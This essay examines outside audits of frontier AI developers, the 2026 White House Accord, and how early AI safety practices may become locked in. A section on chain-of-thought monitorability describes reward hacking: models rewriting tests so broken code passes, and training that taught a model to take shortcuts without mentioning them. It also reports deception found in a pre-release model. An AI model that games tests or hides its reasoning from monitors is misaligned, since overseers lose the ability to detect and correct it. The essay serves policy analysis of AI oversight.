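| Year | Outside tests of models | Audits against a company's own policy | Audits against a common standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Developers invite experts and a nonprofit | None, as the first framework appears only in September | None, though ISO publishes a standard for managing AI in December |
| 2024 | British and American government institutes begin testing | Anthropic promises a roughly yearly outside review | Companies begin to earn certificates under the ISO standard |
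| 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories for them | California considers yearly audits and drops them | Anthropic obtains an ISO certificate |
| 2026 | Washington asks companies to submit models voluntarily | METR reviews part of Anthropic's risk report, and six companies agree to hire auditors | ISO certificates only |

The ISO/IEC 42001 standard covers how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and keeps records. It sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so a company with a dangerous model could pass an audit if its processes and records met the standard.

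### Testing by invitation

METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals, tested early versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI provided before the model's release in March 2023. METR could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and it never had the final version, which could handle longer texts.

Governments asked for access too. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute. The British institute published its first results in May 2024 for five models, which it identified only by colours. In August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes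 published their report on 19 November, so the first customers could not consult it.

Outside evaluators could advise a company but had no power to block a release. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found so much deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4 that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic trained the model further, released a later version and published Apollo's advice in the model's system card. That August METR published its assessment of GPT-5 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the text. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account.

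California nearly required developers to disclose such conditions. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made developers report how much access an evaluator had before release and for how long, whether the evaluator was independent, and what it could not tell the public or officials. The final law requires large developers only to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved.

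In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days. Thirty days is enough for quick tests of a model's knowledge but not for a laboratory trial like Anthropic's, which outlasted the models it was testing. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order states it creates no licensing or approval requirement, so a company can release a model whatever the testers find.

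The American institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, had more experience with such tests than most of the government. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the order gave it no role.

*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation of its models will produce meaningful oversight. The same doubt applies whenever a developer chooses the evaluator and sets the terms. The California expert group whose report shaped SB 53 classed evaluators under contract to a developer as second parties. It reserved "third party" for people with no commercial ties to the company, and argued that thousands of them would find problems that a small hired team would miss.

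### How California dropped the audit

California came closest to a common standard with SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers hire an outside auditor and created a state board to write auditing standards. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

The committee's July 2025 amendments to SB 53 were more modest. From 2030, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether a large developer followed its own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to check. The developer would have had to give the auditor all the information needed, keep the full report, and send the attorney general a short summary within 30 days. The public would have seen only anonymised information, so it could not have known which companies had failed. Auditors who broke the rules could also have been fined.

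The committee thought developers, like students, should not grade themselves. It chose 2030 for the audit requirement because commenters on the expert group's draft had warned of few qualified auditors, no agreed standards and little access to models. These were fair objections, but a market for auditors is unlikely to grow if nobody has to hire one, and the committee argued that creating such markets is part of a government's job. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

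An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required independent audits. The law that Governor Hochul signed does not, but it creates an office to oversee AI developers. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk. A company can skip this test if the model is similar to one already known to be acceptably safe, or if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must treat the missing test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the developer has no say in choosing them.

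### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Later announcements list xAI under its parent, SpaceX. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that three of the six companies had recently disclosed that models under test had reached other organisations' systems. Anthropic alone had reported four such cases.

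Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
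4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find.

An outside auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company itself defines how they should operate. An auditor might find that a monitor reviews every conversation it is supposed to, without judging whether the monitor catches the dangerous ones.

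The Accord differs from the rules for certificate authorities (CAs) at almost every step:

| | Web certificates | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The CA/Browser Forum, plus each browser maker for its own list | Each company, until the six agree on common standards |
| Who picks the auditor | The CA, from firms qualified under the WebTrust or ETSI rules | The company, with no rules on who qualifies |
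| Who receives the report | Browser makers, with a short version for the public | A committee of the company's board |
| What follows a failure | A browser maker can remove the CA | The company fixes the problem |

The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and the Accord says it may eventually make sense to put its steps into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force took a harder tone in October, when it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Accord names no penalty, but the Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deception, as it could have done with false P3P codes.

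The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, they will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they plan to put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. So the auditors will start work up to a month before there are standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date obliges them to finish.

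In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the Accord as a step towards self-regulation but noted that it leaves questions open. Auditors were less satisfied. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a giant loophole because nobody audits the auditors. In a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor asks for rules to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both have a commercial interest, since qualification rules would favour established firms like theirs, and Desai's company, Schellman, issued Anthropic's ISO certificate. But Hallam-Baker described the same problem among CAs.

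### Who could act on a bad audit

Audits of certificate authorities could miss serious faults, as DigiNotar's did, but they still mattered because browser makers could reject an authority that had not been audited. No one excludes AI developers for lacking an audit, although several parties might be able to.

Governments have the clearest power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer or order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Google could drop Entrust by announcement because it controls Chrome's root store, but the Commission would have to make a case and defend it in court. The American government could refuse to buy from a company without a satisfactory audit, and it could write that condition into many of its contracts without a new law.

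Many AI models run on computers rented from cloud providers. SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters check whether customers meant to train a model the bill covered, with penalties starting at $50,000. A provider could likewise ask customers for an audit report. But Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would hurt its own investment by refusing service. Google, Meta and SpaceX have their own data centres.

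Insurers have a better motive than most to want careful audits, because careless ones lose them money. In 2025 the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began to combine a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. Other insurers were asking American regulators to let them exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies, partly because they had too little record of past losses to price them. Insurers can also influence developers only on the risks they cover. No insurer is likely to fully cover the catastrophes that SB 53 describes, and a developer can go without insurance.

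Large customers have made one kind of audit almost compulsory. No law requires online software suppliers to have a SOC 2 report, an auditor's opinion on their security controls, but many businesses will not buy from a supplier without one. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) urges employers to check AI suppliers themselves, noting that the Accord names no auditors. But customers mostly ask about risks to themselves. A bank has more reason to ask whether a model will leak its data than whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon. Websites likewise had little reason to pay for a careful certificate authority.

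### Licensed private auditors

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set targets, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident, and license private firms to make sure AI developers met them. Each developer would have to hire one of these firms but could choose which. A firm that let its clients miss the targets would lose its licence.

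SB 813, a California bill of 2025, would have encouraged developers to have their models certified without requiring it. The attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify models, and the original bill gave developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Critics objected that victims would bear the losses if a certifier made a mistake, and the bill did not become law that year. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched an institute that promotes audits of the leading developers but does not sell them. It proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a brief look at a company's documents from a deep investigation.

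The most serious objection is that developers would shop for lenient auditors. There are only about half a dozen leading developers, so an auditor that works for two of them would lose half of that business if one left. There is good evidence from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat that this kind of dependence matters. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and re-measured a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The economists made all the changes together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered most. A chimney reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether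 a company's safety controls are adequate.

Designers of such schemes have not settled how to accredit outside overseers, how to control conflicts of interest or who would be liable for mistakes. In *Verifying The Stack* (2026), the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal proposes a permanent role for outside overseers in the deployment of American AI but leaves these questions open. The firm declares its own interest in the idea.

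Accountants faced the same problems after the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved its accounts, collapsed in 2001. Congress set up a board to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies, and barred those firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, a meaningful step, but argues that oversight will begin too late unless developers keep records as they work and someone truly independent verifies them.

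## Does the internet record carry over to AI safety?

People who compare AI with the early internet usually want to show that today's choices will be hard to undo. Their argument has four steps:

1. Early internet conventions outlived the conditions that produced them.
2. They lasted because others built on them, gatekeepers enforced them or laws cited them, more than because they were the best designs available.
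3. Early AI safety practices share these features.
4. So some of these practices will set lasting terms for the industry.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whose advice shaped SB 53, makes much the same case. It argues that the internet's first designers worked for a small community whose members trusted one another, and that their design choices persisted after strangers joined. A 1976 article documented 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to make systems more secure. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. He only wanted to count the computers on the internet, but within a day the worm had reached 5% to 10% of them and he could not stop it. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses remained,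 and by 2002 they "had effectively become locked in". The report concludes that governments have limited time to build safety into AI.

They add the caveats that history "never repeats precisely" and that AI developers, unlike the internet's designers, can test a system in isolation and control its release. They also describe rules that changed over time. Building codes change constantly as engineers learn more, and American law required seat belts in new cars nine years after Volvo introduced the modern design.

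The worm is a mixed example of lock-in because only one of the weaknesses it used, the habit of letting machines trust each other's users, was a convention. It also got in through weak passwords and through faults in two programs, which administrators fixed within days.

### What lasted and what changed

The first step holds for the structure of the internet conventions but much less for their details. Robots.txt and the browser makers' lists of trusted CAs are still in use, but robots.txt has gained a new purpose, and nearly all the current certificate rules came later. Ad exchanges kept OpenRTB but changed their pricing rule.

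Each convention settled who decides, and that part lasted: the site owner writes the file, the browser maker keeps the list, and the exchange describes the reader. If AI safety follows the same pattern, early choices about who sets a threshold and who receives a report will outlast any particular threshold.

### The keyboard dispute

The second step depends on whether conventions can survive without being good. Paul David's keyboard history became the standard example because he thought there was a much better layout, which August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. On that evidence, typists had stayed with the inferior QWERTY layout for decades because everyone else used it.

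The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy study had measured the Dvorak and QWERTY groups differently, and that Dvorak had reportedly run it himself. In a 1956 government study by Earle Strong, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. Strong then gave QWERTY typists extra practice too, and they improved more than the Dvorak group. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that early typewriter makers competed hard, so QWERTY had to beat rivals.

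In later work, they separated three kinds of persistence. A convention may last without harming anyone. It may turn out to be inferior in a way nobody could have foreseen. Or people may know of a better alternative that is worth the cost of switching and still not switch. Only the third is a mistake that a government could have corrected at the time, and they thought proven cases of it were rare.

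They have the stronger argument about keyboards, but the second step requires only a weaker claim, that something other than quality often determines which of several adequate designs is adopted. Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are better evidence for this than QWERTY. The two signals are technically almost identical, so quality can hardly explain why companies ignored Do Not Track but pay fines for ignoring Global Privacy Control.

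### What the survivors hide

Anyone who looks only at conventions that lasted will overestimate how often conventions last. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) mentions a dataset of more than 1,400 standards related to AI. Suppose large companies endorse 280 of them, 20 of those are still in use in 2045, and all the others disappear. A historian who studies the 20 survivors will find that large companies endorsed every one, and may conclude that such backing makes a standard last. But only 20 of the 280 endorsed standards, or 7%, would have survived.

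Some internet conventions had little effect even though at least one major browser backed them, including P3P, Do Not Track, Protected Audience and the green address bar. A gatekeeper's support was therefore not enough. It worked for ads.txt and certificates, where gatekeepers could check compliance.

Even these failures are well known. A proposal abandoned after a week on a mailing list leaves little trace, so nobody knows what share of early conventions lasted. The share is probably lower than the well-documented cases suggest.

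### Six companies instead of half a billion websites

As with the internet conventions, companies adopted AI safety practices voluntarily, peers criticised companies that did not, and legislators then wrote some of the practices into law. At least one AI practice also builds directly on an internet convention. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the index that scores AI developers, gives Google a point for explaining how site owners can use robots.txt to opt out of training.

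About half a billion websites relied on robots.txt by 2019, while six companies signed the White House Accord. In Arthur's model, a user values format A at 8 and format B at 10, plus 0.5 for each other user of the same format. If six companies all use A and all prefer B, each gets 10.5 by staying. A company that switches alone gets 10, but if all six switch together, each gets 12.5. Six companies can arrange that in one meeting, which would be impossible for half a billion websites. A departure is also more serious in a group of six, because each company makes up a large share of the industry.

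A company can also rewrite its own safety policy. Google published three versions of its framework in 16 months, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped commitments from theirs. The companies' policies probably don't amount to one convention, either. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) found no consensus on how to report safety information and described companies' ethics initiatives as bespoke. Reporting has improved since, but system cards are still hard to compare.

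Governments, however, have moved much faster on AI safety. Robots.txt was 12 years old when a court first relied on it, in *Field v. Google*, while California wrote safety frameworks into law two years after Anthropic published the first one. Legislators can therefore lock in a practice before much else depends on it. Faveri and colleagues note that copying existing rules into law simplifies matters but further entrenches those rules, as happened with the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

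AI practices also become outdated in a way that protocols do not. A robots.txt file from 1994 still works because crawlers still request pages by address, but a biology test from 2023 reveals little about a model that answers every question correctly. Sometimes developers release a model before a relevant test exists. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because there was no benchmark for it.

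Public reaction may also break the pattern. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, counts lock-in among the forces that will shape AI, but expects people to organise for and against it in ways that could reverse its course. He calls his historical analogies "mainly heuristic".

Together, these differences make an AI practice easier to change than an internet protocol while it remains company policy. Once it is in a statute, only legislators can change it, and they may act more slowly than the models change.

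### Leaving a model's written reasoning alone

Almost no law backs the AI convention of having models reason in readable text. As Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, a language model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step, so it works through a hard problem by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. Since most of it is in ordinary language, people or other programs can search it for signs that the model plans to cheat.

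In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose a model is asked to repair a program but instead rewrites the test so that the broken program passes, and mentions this in its reasoning. If the grader reads the reasoning and deducts points for the admission, the model can raise its score either by cheating less or by no longer mentioning the cheating. Several developers therefore try to grade only a model's actions and answers, not its reasoning.

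AI companies have not always kept models' reasoning hidden from the graders used in training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers an error that exposed the reasoning to the grader in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected two earlier models. Redwood Research thinks that checking 100 random episodes would probably have revealed the error. At a rate of 8%, the chance of missing it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. If an error affected only one episode in 10,000, the same check would find it about 1% of the time. OpenAI built an automatic search and found that the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, had been exposed to graders. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it reported no clear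 loss of monitorability and kept its policy against grading the reasoning.

Google's account is the most informative because Google measured an effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

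Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% rise, 1,260 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

Someone who relied on the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by a tenth, when it had grown by a quarter. The run was small and not part of any released model, but in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

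A developer can follow the rule perfectly and still end up with less of a model's reasoning to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, names other pressures, such as much heavier use of training that rewards only results. In September 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's Astra does part of its reasoning by running calculations through the same layers repeatedly, without writing anything. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent for other companies.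 Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for such a report to the AI Office.

The rule may also be wrong, or at least too broad. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training models to make their reasoning easier to monitor. If this works, a developer that does not train the reasoning would give up a safety improvement. But a model might instead learn to produce reasoning that satisfies the grader without revealing more.

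### The four questions

The table applies the same four questions to the internet conventions and to the AI practices.

| Convention | What happens to a party that ignores it? | Who can change it? | Who can check? | Does a law or court rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internet** | | | | |
| robots.txt | Usually nothing, unless the site blocks it | The IETF, though crawler operators may not follow | Site owners, from their logs | EU copyright law, in part |
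| Certificate rules | Browser makers remove the CA | Browser makers, and CAs by vote | Auditors, and anyone who reads the logs | EU law limits browser makers' choices |
| Hash lists for abuse images | Little in the US, possible fines in Britain | The nonprofits that keep the lists | Very few outsiders | British codes of practice |
| OpenRTB | It cannot trade easily | IAB Tech Lab, if large companies agree | Trading partners, but not for later use of data | EU rulings on the consent string |
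| P3P | Internet Explorer blocked some cookies | W3C | Only the website, for accuracy | Regulators called it binding but did not enforce it |
| Do Not Track | Nothing | W3C and browser makers | Outsiders, in part | A California disclosure rule and a Berlin ruling |
| Global Privacy Control | Fines in some states | Its designers and state regulators | Outsiders, in part | California and several other states |
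| **AI** | | | | |
| System cards | Fines in California if there is no report at all | Each developer, above the legal minimum | Anyone, for publication, but few for accuracy | California law and the EU Code |
| Capability thresholds | Fines for breaking a published framework | Each developer | The developer and evaluators it admits | State laws and the EU Code |
| The 10²⁶ threshold | Fines for neglecting the duties that follow | State legislatures | The developer, while outsiders estimate | California and New York |
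| Incident reports | Fines for large developers | Legislatures | Hardly anyone, unless the incident leaks | State laws and the EU Code |
| Outside audits | Criticism | The companies | The auditor and a board committee | The EU Code requires outside tests, with exceptions |
| Training opt-out | Nothing in the US, perhaps a copyright claim in the EU | The companies, or the IETF if it adopts the draft | Only the AI company | Probably EU copyright law |
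| Not penalising written reasoning | Criticism | Each developer | Only the developer | The EU Code covers reporting only |

The AI practices have about as much legal backing as the internet conventions, but they are checked much less well. Several resemble P3P in this respect. But an outsider with access could check some of them quite easily. For example, Redwood Research suggests altering a model's reasoning, leaving the rest of the episode unchanged, and seeing whether the score changes. An auditor could run that test without judging whether the model is safe.

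### What is likely to last

The estimates below are the author's judgments, not the results of a formula. A practice "lasts" if most leading American developers still follow it at the end of 2031, whether by law or by choice. For the 10²⁶ threshold, "lasts" means the number is still in California's law.

| Practice | Chance of lasting | Likely form | What would prove the estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
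| System cards | 90% | A legal minimum, with a voluntary part of varying length | Two leading developers release major models in 2027 with no public report, and no state acts |
| Incident reports | 85% | Confidential reports to governments, with a wider definition than California's | Congress overrides the state laws without creating its own duty to report |
| Capability thresholds | 75% | Each company's own definitions, with new levels replacing today's | Regulators accept frameworks that contain no thresholds |
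| Training opt-out | 70% | A rule in robots.txt, perhaps under another name | Google or Microsoft is still not reading the signal at the end of 2027 |
| Outside audits | 60% | A yearly opinion on a company's controls, not on its models | Fewer than three of the six Accord companies complete an audit by the end of 2027 |
| The 10²⁶ threshold | 40% | One test among several for who is covered | Legislators reject a proposal to replace it, and other states copy it |
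| Not penalising written reasoning | 30% | A narrower ban on punishing admissions of misbehaviour | Regulators adopt the full rule, or auditors routinely check for it |

System cards and incident reports come first because laws already require a version of each and the companies have set up staff and software to produce them. Capability thresholds have legal support too, but SB 53 leaves their content to the companies, so it protects the practice of having thresholds but not any particular threshold.

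The training opt-out is easy to adopt, as ads.txt was, but outsiders cannot check compliance, so the opt-out may stay in use without having much effect. Audits have fixed start dates but no penalty for a poor result.

California's compute threshold is hard to change, which would normally help it last. But the yearly review of the law's definitions may prompt a change, and Bommasani and colleagues had advised lawmakers to allow for replacing the measure as well as updating the number. Congress could also end it, and a single act could end several of these practices at once, so the estimates are not independent.

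The rule about written reasoning has the weakest outside support, but unlike Do Not Track, it benefits the developer that follows it, because the developer's own monitors depend on the text. Redwood Research estimated that a reasonably reliable safeguard would take one person a couple of weeks. New designs and training methods threaten the rule more than the effort of following it does. OpenAI finds its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor today but warns that this may not last.
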